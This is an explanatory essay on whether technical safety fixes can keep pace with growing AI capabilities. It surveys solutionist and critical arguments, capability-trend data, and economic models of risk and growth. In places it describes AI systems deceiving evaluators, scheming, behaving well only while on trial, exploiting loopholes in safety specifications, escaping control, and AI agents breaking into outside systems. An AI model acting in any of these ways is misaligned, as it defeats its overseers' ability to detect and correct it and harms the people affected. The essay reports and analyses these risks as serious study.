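# Solutionism and AI risk: can technical fixes keep pace with capability growth?

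## What the argument claims

Solutionism is the view that people can solve the problems technology creates through further effort and progress, so the right response to a risk is to work on a fix. In debates about artificial intelligence (AI), it appears mostly as an objection to warnings that advanced AI could be dangerous. The objection is that most major technologies were dangerous at first and engineers made them safe. The warnings are often about more than faulty products, and some researchers think that AI could pose an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects.

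Capabilities are the things an AI system can do, such as writing software or finding the weak point in a bank's network, whether or not anyone wants them done. Alignment means making the system pursue what its developers and users intend. Progress in one does not guarantee progress in the other, since a model that gets better at finding weak points does not necessarily become more likely to report them. Alignment is one kind of safety fix, which is any technical measure that prevents, detects or limits harm from an AI system. Much of the worry about AI is that capabilities will advance faster than these fixes.

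Set out in steps, the solutionist objection runs like this:

1. New technologies create problems, some of them serious.
2. People have usually solved these problems with more knowledge and more technology.
3. AI is a technology of this kind.
4. So people will solve the dangers of AI as they appear.

The word "usually" allows exceptions, which matters if a single exception could be beyond repair. Critics most directly attack the claim that AI is a technology like the others. The argument also has a logical gap, because its conclusion includes a claim about timing ("as they appear") and none of its three premises does. All three could be true even if people had solved every problem forty years late. To reach the conclusion, a solutionist has to add the premise that the fix arrives before the harm becomes unacceptable, and support it with separate evidence.

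### A criticism and a programme

Evgeny Morozov popularized the term "solutionism" in his 2013 book *To Save Everything, Click Here*. In an extract published in Policy Options, he calls the word "unabashedly pejorative" and explains that he borrowed it from architecture and urban planning, where it described a preference for monumental, narrow answers to complex and disputed problems. He argues that solutionists start engineering after presuming a problem they should have investigated, and that some of the things they want to remove, such as inefficiency and ambiguity in politics, are often virtues. He accepts that their fixes may work, but fears that they change the problem in the process of solving it. For example, online courses can deliver facts cheaply, and cost-conscious administrators may then let them replace the training in critical thought that he takes education to be.

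In this passage, Morozov is criticizing Silicon Valley's plans for civic and everyday life, and he says explicitly that he does not advocate inaction. His point also applies to AI. If a developer defines a safe system as one that passes a certain set of tests, it can solve that problem completely without making progress on the original one.

Later critics have used "tech solutionism" or "techno-solutionism" for a broader belief, that every problem has a technological solution. Hill (2024), in *Do All Problems Have Technical Fixes?*, tried to reconstruct the premises behind it. She started from the idea that any lack is a problem and any problem should be fixed, then looked for a property of computing products that would make them the right fix. She found that neither "smarter" nor "more efficient" justified the conclusion, and she concluded that technology leaders were guided by enthusiasm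 rather than reasoning. The objection to AI risk is stronger, because it has premises and there is evidence for or against each of them.

Jason Crawford, founder of the Roots of Progress Institute, adopted the same word, solutionism, as the name of a programme. In *Why I'm a Proud Solutionist*, an opinion piece for MIT Technology Review that he excerpted on his blog, The Roots of Progress, he urged people to be "fundamentally neither optimists nor pessimists, but solutionists". *A plea for solutionism on AI safety*, also published by The Roots of Progress, applies the idea to AI and addresses readers who favour technology and are tempted to dismiss its dangers. Crawford argues that they should acknowledge the risks, help identify them and come up with a plan, partly because the risks are real and partly because a worried public will adopt somebody's plan, which should be one that lets development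 continue.

Crawford gives the fullest definition in *Progress happens because solutions create new problems to solve*, chapter 5 of his book *The Techno-Humanist Manifesto*. There he rejects techno-solutionism outright. He writes that some solutions come from law, education or culture, and that driver licensing and campaigns against drunk driving have helped make roads safer, as seat belts have. So Crawford and the critics of techno-solutionism agree more than their vocabulary suggests. He also borrows the physicist David Deutsch's idea that every solution creates new problems, and he asks whether each new problem is better to have than the last and whether people can solve it too. An existential risk fits badly into this sequence of problems and solutions because it could bring the sequence to an end.

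### Three versions of the objection

People who argue about solutionism and AI tend to run together positions that need quite different evidence.

The complacent version holds that people will deal with the dangers in the ordinary course of business, without special effort. The four steps above, read literally, come closest to this. Crawford describes a camp that is optimistic to the point of complacency, though he names nobody in it. His own examples are evidence against that view, because the fixes he recounts for electrical fires, toxic drugs and smog all came from people who set out to find them. They don't show what happens when nobody makes the effort. Crawford also acknowledges that the older habit of learning from disasters worked, except that "people had to die before safety measures were put in place".

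Crawford holds the conditional version: people can solve the problems if they work on them. He accepts that progress brings risks, and lists "rogue AI" among them, alongside pollution and radiation. He also thinks some of the work is under way. He notes that before releasing its o1 model, OpenAI tested whether the model could help people create biological or nuclear threats, whether it could copy itself to another system, and whether it would scheme against its user. He leaves open whether such work is enough. In his view, critics who say AI developers do too little about safety and critics who say they do too much could both be right, if the effort goes to minor risks. The conditional version is therefore not a forecast that the fixes will come in time.

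His position on slowing down is more complicated than his slogans. He wants people to look for risks in order to make technology safer, not to slow or stop progress. Yet he accepts that testing delays new drugs and thinks the delay is worthwhile, and he tells technologists that it is up to them to judge when a technology is ready. A technologist who judged an AI system unready would presumably have to hold it back.

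The accelerationist version goes further and holds that faster progress is safer. The usual reference for it is *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, but the text does not go that far. Andreessen writes that there is no material problem, whether created by nature or technology, "that cannot be solved with more technology". He endorses accelerationism, which he defines as "the conscious and deliberate propulsion of technological development". He also asserts that any slowing of AI will cause deaths that AI could have prevented, including deaths from car crashes and pandemics, and he lists "existential risk" among the names used for what he describes as a long campaign of demoralization.

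Andreessen argues that delaying AI forgoes benefits. That could be true even if speed also raised the risk, so none of this is an argument that building AI faster lowers the danger from AI. He supports his central claim with the examples of starvation, darkness, cold, heat, isolation, pandemics and poverty, none of which technology created. He does discuss pollution elsewhere, arguing that advanced societies improve their environment and stagnant ones ruin it. On loss of control, he offers only the assurance that "we are, have been, and will always be the masters of technology". The arguments for the stronger claim, that faster growth lowers total risk, come from economists who have modelled it.

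In *Techno-optimists will doom us all*, Ashcroft makes a different objection to Andreessen. She describes his creed as using technology to solve the problems of technology, and argues that the promise of a technical answer lets people avoid the social, political and economic sacrifices that other answers require. This objection applies more strongly to Andreessen than to Crawford, who has already conceded that law and culture are part of the solution.

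### What "keeping pace" can mean

Each version depends on whether safety can keep pace with capabilities, and people use that phrase in at least three ways.

- Equal growth: safety improves at the same rate as capabilities. If capabilities double in a year, so does safety.
- Sufficient safety: safety stays above the level that the stakes require, whatever the two growth rates are.
- Meeting a deadline: a given fix exists before a given date, such as the release of a system that would be dangerous without it.

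C(t) is capabilities at time t, S(t) is safety, and R(t) is the level of safety the stakes require. Equal growth means that the ratio S(t)/C(t) stays constant. Sufficient safety means that S(t) ≥ R(t) at every t. Meeting a deadline means that T(fix) ≤ T(deadline) for a single fix.

An invented example shows how safety can grow as fast as capabilities and still be insufficient. A company's AI agents take 1,000 consequential actions a year. One action in 10,000 goes badly wrong without anyone catching it, and each failure costs $1 million. The expected loss is 1,000 × 1/10,000 × $1 million, or $100,000 a year. The company and its insurer can tolerate an expected loss of up to $1 million a year. Now suppose capabilities double every year, so that the agents take twice as many actions and each failure costs twice as much because the company trusts them with larger matters. Suppose safety also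 doubles every year, so that the failure rate halves.

| Year | Actions | Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1 in 10,000 | $1 million | $0.1 million |
| 1 | 2,000 | 1 in 20,000 | $2 million | $0.2 million |
| 2 | 4,000 | 1 in 40,000 | $4 million | $0.4 million |
| 3 | 8,000 | 1 in 80,000 | $8 million | $0.8 million |
| 4 | 16,000 | 1 in 160,000 | $16 million | $1.6 million |

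Safety has doubled each time capabilities have doubled, and the expected number of failures has stayed at 0.1 a year. The expected loss still passes the limit in year 4 because failures have become more damaging. To hold the loss steady, the company would have to cut the failure rate to a quarter of its value each year. Suppose its engineers then find a fix that makes failures ten times rarer. In year 5 this would cut the expected loss from $3.2 million to $320,000, well within the limit. But if the fix is ready only in year 5, the loss will already have passed the limit.

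Safety can also lag behind capabilities for years and still be sufficient, if it began with a wide margin or if people keep the systems away from high-stakes uses. Expected loss is a lenient measure because it averages over years and assumes that more will follow, an assumption that fails after an existential catastrophe.

### How fast capabilities are growing

The best-known measure of how fast AI capabilities are growing comes from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines a model's 50% time horizon as the length of task, counted in the time a human expert needs, at which the model is expected to succeed half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, not how long a model can work unattended. On METR's original plot, the horizon of frontier models (the most capable in existence at a given time) doubled every four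 months, or grew eightfold in a year, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review. By May 2026, METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable values above 16 hours. Its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added longer and more open-ended tasks. Newsroom America reports that some capabilities are still growing exponentially but that models lag on judgment, and that METR's staff found none of the evaluations designed by the models useful.

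Statisticians and amateurs have since checked the figures. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, accounted for uncertainty in the human completion times, which METR had treated as exactly known. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation, but the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are about equally hard for AI systems. Raising the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases.

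AI systems score lower on real work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that the company's agents' success on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam concludes from this kind of data that forecasts built on METR's chart badly overstate the level and growth of what AI can do in practice. He is persuasive about the level, but a success rate that doubles in seven months is not slow growth. His point, however, concerns the stricter standard of 80% success, where he finds progress well behind the forecasts.

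The Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, combines many benchmarks into one scale. In November 2026, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) reported in *The Epoch Brief* that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored a record 174, higher than the trend before OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra predicted. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that METR spent eleven weeks working on Anthropic's internal data. METR estimated that, since October 2025, the company's models had been improving at 1.9 times their earlier rate on Anthropic's own version of the index, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that the true speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3 to 3 times, that the index favours tasks that are easy to check, and that Anthropic removed from the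 public report most of the evidence METR found most useful.

METR attributes most of the speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. In the comment thread *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic may simply have got the same boost as OpenAI, but later. OpenAI's pace of progress also doubled in 2024, around when models trained to reason at length arrived. On this reading, each company has sped up once and otherwise progressed in a roughly straight line on the index.

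Progress across the same models can be linear on Epoch's index and exponential on METR's chart. This is a problem for defining "keeping pace" as equal growth, because the rate safety has to match depends on the scale used to measure capabilities.

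## Arguments from principle for and against expecting fixes in time

The solutionist objection depends on the premise that fixes will arrive before the harm becomes unacceptable. Some writers have argued for or against that premise from general claims about knowledge, machines and institutions.

### Soluble problems

The most ambitious case for optimism comes from Deutsch, the physicist from whom Crawford took the idea that every solution creates new problems. In *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011), Deutsch holds that problems are inevitable and soluble. He argues that if no law of nature forbids a change people want to make, such as curing a disease or keeping an AI system under control, then only a lack of knowledge can prevent it. If the known laws permitted a change but no amount of knowledge could bring it about, that impossibility would be a further regularity in nature, and therefore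 another law.

If this is right, a controllable superintelligence (an AI system far more capable than people at nearly every intellectual task) is either physically impossible or achievable with the right knowledge. So the fact that nobody yet knows how to control one doesn't mean that control is impossible. But the argument doesn't establish how long acquiring that knowledge would take. Drugs that kill the plague bacterium were physically possible in 1348, but people didn't find them until some six hundred years later. Deutsch himself accepts that earlier civilizations perished for lack of knowledge they could have acquired.

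He also argues that nobody can predict the growth of knowledge, because predicting a discovery in detail would mean having already made it. He uses this against forecasts of doom, which can't account for solutions that people have yet to think of, but it counts equally against forecasts of rescue. AI capabilities also grow through discovery, so anyone who hopes for a surprise breakthrough in safety should allow for one in capabilities. A safety method does little harm by arriving ten years early but may be useless if it arrives ten years late.

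Deutsch comes closest to an argument about timing when he recommends rapid progress as a defence against unforeseen dangers, on the grounds that a rich society that learns quickly will cope with them best. This works well for an asteroid, whose arrival doesn't depend on how fast society progresses, but less well for a danger that progress itself produces, because faster progress also brings that danger sooner.

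### Learning from small failures

Rohin Shah's argument does involve time. In August 2019 Shah, then a doctoral student at Berkeley, told the research group AI Impacts why he was fairly optimistic (*Conversation with Rohin Shah*). He predicted that AI would improve gradually, so that systems would "fail in not extinction-level ways before they fail in extinction-level ways", and that researchers would learn from the smaller failures. He was counting on warning shots, failures serious enough to prompt a response but small enough to recover from.

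Shah estimated a very roughly 90% chance that AI would not cause extinction by working against people, even without extra effort from longtermists, who give special weight to the far future. Bergal (2019), in *Rohin Shah on reasons for AI optimism*, called this figure unusually large. Shah's position is close to the complacent version of solutionism, since he relies on ordinary AI researchers doing their jobs. Yet his estimate still leaves about a one in ten chance of extinction from AI systems that pursue goals of their own, and it does not cover misuse or other existential risks.

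The argument works only if small failures come first, and people notice them, understand the cause and repair it before a more dangerous system is in use. As evidence that researchers respond, Shah cites the large body of work on fairness that appeared once people noticed that AI systems treated some groups unfairly. He acknowledges that developers kept deploying those systems in the meantime, and he thinks they were right to, because the benefits outweighed the unfairness. The example supports his claim that researchers take up a problem once they see it, but it is weaker evidence that they finish in time, because society could tolerate unfair systems while the work went on.

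Diagnosis is harder when a system is deceptive. Shah thinks that if AI causes extinction, it will almost certainly have deceived people first, and he would be very surprised if nobody had caught a smaller deception earlier. His interviewers asked whether developers might fail to recognize what was wrong and release a bigger version. He replied that deliberate concealment would prompt an investigation, but conceded that he had no particular argument that people couldn't misread it. He also expected more powerful systems to be easier to interpret, because they would learn concepts that people use, such as deception or three-dimensional space. That would make diagnosis easier, but he presented this expectation as an intuition and called it sketchier than his main argument.

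Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, quote Shah's argument and reply that no researcher knows how fast AI will advance or how a future system might fail, so it is prudent to prepare for the worst case. Shah could accept that advice without changing his 90% estimate. Their survey sorts sceptical arguments by the type of mistaken thinking it finds in them, so it isn't a neutral guide to the debate. Their stronger argument is that even a gradual transition to superintelligence could take only ten or twenty years, and safety methods could take longer. They also note that Shah uses "slow takeoff" to mean gradual progress, however many years it takes.

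Even gradual progress can outpace repairs. If engineers take time L to diagnose and fix a failure, and capabilities double every D, then capabilities will have grown by a factor of 2^(L/D) by the time the fix is ready. If D is two years and L is one, the factor is about 1.4, and the fix probably still suits the systems in use. If D is four months, roughly the doubling time of METR's task horizon since 2024, systems can handle tasks eight times as long when a one-year fix is ready, and 64 times as long when a two-year fix is. This growth matters only if fixes work less well on stronger systems, in which case engineers will always be repairing an obsolete model.

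### Slow adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, think that slow adoption will leave time for fixes. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they distinguish between inventing AI methods, developing products, and adopting those products. They hold that both benefits and risks come mainly from deployment, so a sudden advance in a laboratory would not create an equally sudden danger, because people and organizations would still need years to put it to use.

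Their historical model is electricity, whose productivity benefits took nearly forty years to appear after Edison's first central power station, partly because factory owners had to redesign their buildings and the work inside them. They find a similar gap with AI. In August 2024, 40% of American adults used generative AI, but it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours. Adoption is slower still where mistakes are dangerous, and hospitals have good reason to move slowly. A tool from the software company Epic seemed to predict sepsis accurately in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which doctors do after they suspect sepsis.

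Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that an AI system has to prove itself in minor roles before anyone trusts it with major ones. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible steals them or breaks traffic laws, its owners will shut it down and redesign it. Narayanan and Kapoor call deception "a mere engineering problem, albeit an important one", and expect better AI to help people detect it.

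A trial period works well against a robot that steals in plain sight, but less well against a system that behaves properly because it is on trial, which is the case that worries people who write about deception. Calling this an engineering problem doesn't show when it will be solved. Self-driving cars were also an engineering problem, and Narayanan and Kapoor say they took over two decades to develop.

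Slow adoption also protects only against harms that depend on wide adoption. A single attacker can misuse a system that most hospitals and water companies have never used. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that the main defences against misuse belong outside the model, in email filters, browser protections and the screening of orders for biological materials, and that defenders can use AI too. This is a good answer where the defences already exist, but the slow adoption that the essay documents also delays organizations that have to install new ones. Harm can also come before adoption, as in 2026, when AI agents broke into outside organizations' systems while developers were still testing the agents.

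The paper excludes military AI from its analysis and acknowledges that safety regulation would be harder if AI were adopted too quickly for regulators to intervene. It also discusses social media, where regulators were slow to act and researchers still dispute which harms the recommendation algorithms caused. Transport companies learned faster because people can usually trace a crash to the product.

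### Fast machines and slow people

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) raised the problem of speed before there was an AI industry. He observed that people's reaction times and habits set the pace of most human activity, so the industrial revolution had mostly increased the scale of operations rather than shortened them. Countries coped with the resulting tensions by expanding into new territory and forming larger political units, but by 1955 operations had reached the size of the planet and there was no room left to expand. He feared that with nuclear weapons, even minor inventions could be "decisive in less time than would be required to devise specific countermeasures".

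This directly challenges the premise that people will solve the dangers as they appear. Yet von Neumann did not propose stopping technological progress. He thought the branches of technology were so intertwined that only ending all progress would suppress the dangerous ones. *How to be a wise optimist about science and technology?* (Nielsen, 2024) quotes at length the passage in which von Neumann asked whether people could adjust fast enough. The most hopeful answer he could find was that humanity had come through similar tests before. He recommended "patience, flexibility, intelligence" and a long series of small, correct decisions. Someone who holds the conditional version of solutionism could agree with nearly all of this, but would have to give up expecting a general remedy.

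The war that von Neumann feared would come before 1980 did not happen, although nobody built a reliable defence against nuclear missiles. Deterrence and arms-control agreements helped prevent it, and perhaps luck did too. People can evidently survive for a while without a technical fix if they restrain their use of the technology.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, applied the point about speed to machines that learn. The standfirst of *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (Wiener, 1960) warns that such machines "may develop unforeseen strategies at rates that baffle their programmers". People can control a machine only if they understand what it is doing soon enough to intervene, just as a driver must see a wall in time to brake. Wiener also imagined a machine that plays war games by rules that don't match what its country wants. It might win on points at the cost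 of the nation's survival, and such mistakes in the rules matter more when nobody can intervene partway through.

Arthur Samuel, whose draughts-playing program was one of Wiener's examples, replied in *Science* the same year. He wrote that a machine is not a genie and has no will, and that any intentions it appears to have are either ones its programmer specified or subsidiary ones that follow from those by the programmer's rules. This is a fair reply to anyone who imagines a machine rebelling, but Wiener's war-game machine does exactly what its rules require, and Samuel's subsidiary intentions could include ones the programmer never thought of. The reply also fits modern AI less well. Bengio points out in *Reasoning through arguments against taking AI safety seriously* that engineers now design how a system learns and do not directly design its behaviour.

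Narayanan and Kapoor have a better answer on speed. Where people react too slowly, as in a nuclear reactor, engineers use narrow automatic tools for the fast parts and keep people in charge of the whole. A protective device can act as fast as the machine it protects against. Stock markets, for example, have circuit breakers that halt trading when prices move too far. But somebody has to decide in advance what should trigger such a device, and regulators tightened the limits on automated trading only after the Flash Crash of 2010.

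### A single critical attempt

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute argue that ordinary engineering depends on trial and error, which fails when an error kills the engineers. Their argument concerns the first attempt with an AI system powerful enough to defeat humanity if its goals are wrong. It allows for many AI systems and for learning from the weaker ones. They compare that first attempt to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground for years but cannot bring back for repairs.

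The chance of eventually building a safe system depends heavily on whether engineers can survive failed attempts. Suppose each attempt has a 30% chance of success, independently of the others. If engineers can survive nine failures, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds is 1 − 0.7^10, or about 97%, but if the first failure is fatal, it is only 30%. Practice on weaker systems could raise the 30%, and most of the disagreement is about by how much.

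Optimists reply that engineers will have a great deal of practice. In the Future of Humanity Institute's *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments*, Garfinkel suggests that the first system able to do everything a person can do may appear in a world already full of extremely capable systems, many of which may have been superhuman in particular areas for some time. The engineers who build the critical system would then have years of experience with similar systems and powerful tools for checking it.

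Yudkowsky and Soares answer that the earlier systems may differ from the later one in whether they could escape human control. A system too weak to escape gains nothing by trying, so its good behaviour is poor evidence about how a system that could escape would behave. Adam Gleave, another Berkeley student, thought that several unsolved technical problems could plausibly arise without much advance notice, according to an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts (*Conversation with Adam Gleave*).

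Bengio, a computer scientist who chaired the international scientific report on AI safety, describes one way this could happen. Developers give a system a goal G and a safety specification S, which is probably written in ordinary language and therefore incomplete. The system behaves well while G is easy to achieve within every reasonable reading of S. When G becomes difficult, the system has to search harder and is likely to find a reading that satisfies the letter of S but defeats its purpose. Corporate lawyers do the same with legislation, and legislators patch the loopholes afterwards. Bengio doubts that people would get many rounds of patching against a superintelligence. On this account, a weak system might look safe only because it can't search well enough to find the loophole.

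This shows only that lessons from weaker systems could fail to transfer, while the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book requires near certainty that they will. A system might become powerful enough to win without its goals changing at that moment, and researchers can check how well a safety method carries over from one model to the next. Narayanan and Kapoor reject an earlier step in the argument. They doubt that any AI will be meaningfully more capable than people working with AI, so they don't expect a single system to gain overwhelming power. If they are right, someone will be able to try again after most failures. Their argument that people will learn from experience would be much weaker if they are wrong about this.

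### Technologies without an affordable defence

The arguments so far depend on there being a fix to find. In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom considers what happens if a technology has no practical fix. He compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it. Nuclear weapons need scarce materials and large facilities, but nobody knew that before they had done the physics. If anyone could have made a bomb from sand in a kitchen oven, cities might soon have been destroyed.

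Bostrom's hypothesis is that, if technological development continues, it will at some point make the devastation of civilization extremely likely unless the world changes how it governs itself. At present, states have a limited ability to prevent crimes and to act together, and among billions of people there are always a few who want mass destruction. Bostrom claims only that nobody should be confident the hypothesis is false. If it is true, the record of past technologies is a poor guide to the next one. The remedies he considers, such as far more intrusive policing and stronger global government, would be solutions in Deutsch's sense, since people would have to learn how to run them. But they would not be safety fixes, and many people would regard them as another kind of disaster.

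Nielsen, a scientist at the Astera Institute, calls a similar idea "recipes for ruin". These are recipes for catastrophic damage to humanity that are simple and cheap enough for an individual or small group with ordinary education and resources to follow. He knows of none today. As a partial warning, he cites researchers who accidentally made mousepox far more lethal. Later work produced a version that killed even vaccinated mice.

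Nielsen notes that whether something is a recipe for ruin depends partly on what people have already done. A pathogen that would devastate one population might do little to another with immunity, and missiles are less of a threat if an effective shield comes first. In such cases, the defence has to be ready before the threat, so it makes sense to hurry one or delay the other. Nielsen worries more about what he calls dominant recipes, which would be extremely hard to defend against no matter what people had built beforehand. His examples are a cheap way to make a large black hole on Earth, which he finds logically possible but implausible, and self-replicating machines that consume their surroundings, which he finds plausible. Probably the only protection against a dominant recipe is not to develop the science that leads to it.

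He expects superintelligence to speed up the discovery of such recipes. If it does, solving alignment would not be enough, because a perfectly obedient system would be just as dangerous in the hands of a doomsday cult. Bengio adds that an attacker can choose the method that defenders are worst at countering. For example, a hostile AI could develop a pathogen in secret and release it all at once, while doctors were still looking for a treatment.

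Nielsen says he hasn't proved any of this. He takes the existence of such recipes as a premise and suspects that people's views on it come from their training. In his experience, physicists and chemists tend to find it plausible, because they have a sense of what remains to be discovered in matter, and economists tend not to. He says a detailed argument is hard to give because a route to catastrophe that people can already describe doesn't take superhuman intelligence to find. That may be so, but it leaves sceptics with little to test. He acknowledges, as evidence on the other side, that violence has fallen over the past four centuries while technology has given individuals more power. He credits the fall to the norms and institutions that "supply" safety. He thinks people can increase that supply, especially where markets won't pay for it, and he calls his programme of accelerating safety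 together with capabilities "coceleration".

### The selection effect in the track record

The record of civilization-wide dangers can contain only survivals, however large the risks were, because nobody would be left to record a technology that killed everyone. This weakens the comfort that solutionists, and von Neumann in his most hopeful passage, draw from humanity's survival so far.

Suppose humanity has survived ten dangerous technologies, and there are two theories about how dangerous they were. On the mild theory, each had a 1% chance of causing extinction, and on the harsh theory, each had a 20% chance. The probability of surviving all ten is about 90% on the mild theory and 11% on the harsh one. Someone who initially thought the theories equally likely would normally conclude from humanity's survival that the mild theory was about eight times as likely as the harsh one. According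 to the selection argument, however, this person would have seen ten survivals on either theory, because no one would be alive to observe an extinction. Survival would therefore not be evidence for either theory, and the odds would stay even.

Humanity's survival may be some evidence that the dangers it faced were modest, even though no one could have observed its extinction. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a prisoner who faces a large firing squad and finds himself alive after every marksman has missed. The prisoner could not have observed his own death, but he would be right to suspect that the marksmen missed on purpose. How strong this evidence is in humanity's case remains in dispute.

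The selection effect applies only to failures that leave no witnesses. Boiler explosions, poisonous medicines and aircraft crashes all left witnesses, so the record of how people dealt with them is good evidence about recoverable harm. Near misses also stay visible, and many of them would suggest that survival depended partly on luck. The evidence is weakest for extinction, which is the case where the solutionist needs it most.

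### Three rules for technological fixes

Daniel Sarewitz of Arizona State University and Richard Nelson of Columbia University asked in *Nature* in 2008 why research solves some social problems quickly and others hardly at all, and proposed three rules for telling the two apart. ASU News' *Experts detail 'rules' of technological fixes* illustrates the rules by contrasting vaccines, which meet all three, with the teaching of reading, which has improved little over a century despite many new methods.

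**Cause and effect.** The technology itself must provide most of the causal link between the problem and its solution. A vaccine works reliably even in a badly run health system because it addresses nearly all the variables that matter. Alignment meets this condition poorly. The usual method uses human and AI feedback to train a model to produce answers people approve of. Developers also want the model to pursue what they intend in situations nobody has rated, and Bengio says nobody yet knows how to ensure this for systems at or above human level. For misuse, Narayanan and Kapoor explain why the link may be missing altogether. A model asked to write a persuasive email cannot determine whether it is for marketing or fraud, because the harm lies in how the attacker combines the email with other steps.

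**Clear criteria.** People must be able to tell whether a fix works by standards that few would dispute. *The Vaccine Exception*, in Issues in Science and Technology, contrasts vaccines, whose benefits are plain, with masks, whose benefits depend on the material, the fit and how close other people are. Alignment is closer to masks than to vaccines. It has some clear measures, such as how often a model refuses dangerous requests, but an aligned model and a deceptive one could get the same score, so that measure fails in the case that matters most.

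Research helps most when it improves a standardized core, a technique that already exists and that people use in much the same form everywhere. Alignment meets this rule better than it meets the others. Training with feedback is such a technique, and Narayanan and Kapoor credit it with reducing harmful outputs and making language models commercially usable. They also think its weakness against determined misuse is inherent. Researchers can therefore build on it for today's models, but it may be the wrong technique to build on for systems more capable than their human supervisors.

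When a problem fails the rules, Sarewitz advises treating research on it as exploration, with success possible only in the long term and "with a significant chance of failure". That advice would be uncomfortable for anyone facing a deadline of a few years. Some safety fixes outside the model fit the rules much better. For example, if engineers deny a system access to a database, the restriction works whatever the system's goals, and they can test it directly. This supports Narayanan and Kapoor's emphasis on outside defences, at least while those defences can hold against the system.

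However, Almudi, Fatas-Villafranca and Sanchez-Choliz argue in *A formal discussion of the Sarewitz-Nelson rules* that meeting the rules neither guarantees success nor is necessary for it. Alessandro Volta, for example, invented the electric battery by chance, without a supporting theory or a standard technique to improve. They suggest using the rules to screen projects, and score each technology from 0 to 1 on each rule. Among other conditions, any formula that combines the scores must give a total of zero if the score on any rule is zero.

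Several formulas meet those conditions, and they can give different answers. If alignment scored 0.5, 0.5 and 0.8, multiplying the scores would give 0.2, while taking the lowest would give 0.5. Volta's battery would presumably have scored zero on either formula. A low score is a reason not to count on a quick solution, but it can't rule one out.

### The claim that control is impossible

Roman Yampolskiy goes further than the other critics. In *AI: Unexplainable, Unpredictable, Uncontrollable* (2024), he argues that nobody has shown that people can control a superintelligence, and that known limits in computer science and other fields suggest they can't. If he is right, more time would not help, and the only safe course would be not to build one.

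The lack of a demonstration is a good reason for caution, but it doesn't establish impossibility. To do that, Yampolskiy would need to define control precisely and prove that no superintelligent system people could build would satisfy the definition. Such a proof is hard to derive from results in computer science. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general procedure can determine, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. Yet programmers routinely prove that particular programs stop, often because they wrote them with the proof in mind. Similarly, even if no test could tell whether an arbitrary AI system is safe, engineers might still design a particular system that they could prove safe. An impossibility proof would have to rule out every such design, including those nobody has thought of. The more modest claim that nobody will find such a design before somebody builds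 an uncontrollable system requires evidence about how quickly each kind of work is moving, rather than an impossibility proof.

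## Economic models of growth and catastrophe

Accelerationist solutionists need a reason to think that developing dangerous technology faster lowers the total danger. Philip Trammell, an economist at Stanford, and Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee, offer one in *Existential Risk and Growth* (2025). They object to models that treat standing still as perfectly safe, because a society that stands still remains exposed to any risky technology that already exists, such as nuclear weapons. They conclude that the growth rate of technology that minimizes total risk is typically positive and "may easily be high".

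### Less time in danger

Their argument concerns the hazard rate, which is the probability per unit of time that a catastrophe occurs, given that none has occurred yet. In the December 2024 version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) begin by supposing that the hazard rate depends only on the level of technology, A. Society passes through each level once, and each level has its own hazard rate, δ(A). If technology advances at speed Ȧ, society spends a time of dA/Ȧ on each small step dA. Adding up the hazard over all the steps gives the total hazard X:

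X = ∫ δ(A)/Ȧ dA

The probability of never suffering a catastrophe is e^(−X). Doubling the speed halves the time spent at every level, and so halves X.

Suppose a dangerous stage of technological development lasts 30 years, carries a hazard of 2% a year and leads to complete safety. The total hazard is 30 × 0.02 = 0.6, so the chance of survival is e^(−0.6), or about 55%. If society gets through the same stage in 15 years at the same annual hazard, the total hazard is 0.3 and the chance of survival is about 74%.

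Acceleration can still raise the risk in the next few years, because society reaches the more dangerous levels of technology sooner. The benefit comes from leaving those levels sooner, which requires that technology eventually become safe. If technology stays dangerous forever, a temporary acceleration makes no difference, because a catastrophe is certain eventually.

Permanent stagnation also makes a catastrophe certain, though perhaps not for a very long time. In the discussion *Leopold Aschenbrenner returns to x risk and growth*, a commenter points out that stagnation might be better if risk is low today and the peak ahead is high. If today's hazard were 0.01% a year, a society that stopped growing now would have a 90% chance of surviving the next thousand years, against 55% for one that kept growing through the peak in risk. Growth would give the better chance of survival only over periods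 longer than about 6,000 years. Most proposals to slow AI also involve a delay, which adds limited exposure to risk, rather than permanent stagnation.

### Wealth and the demand for safety

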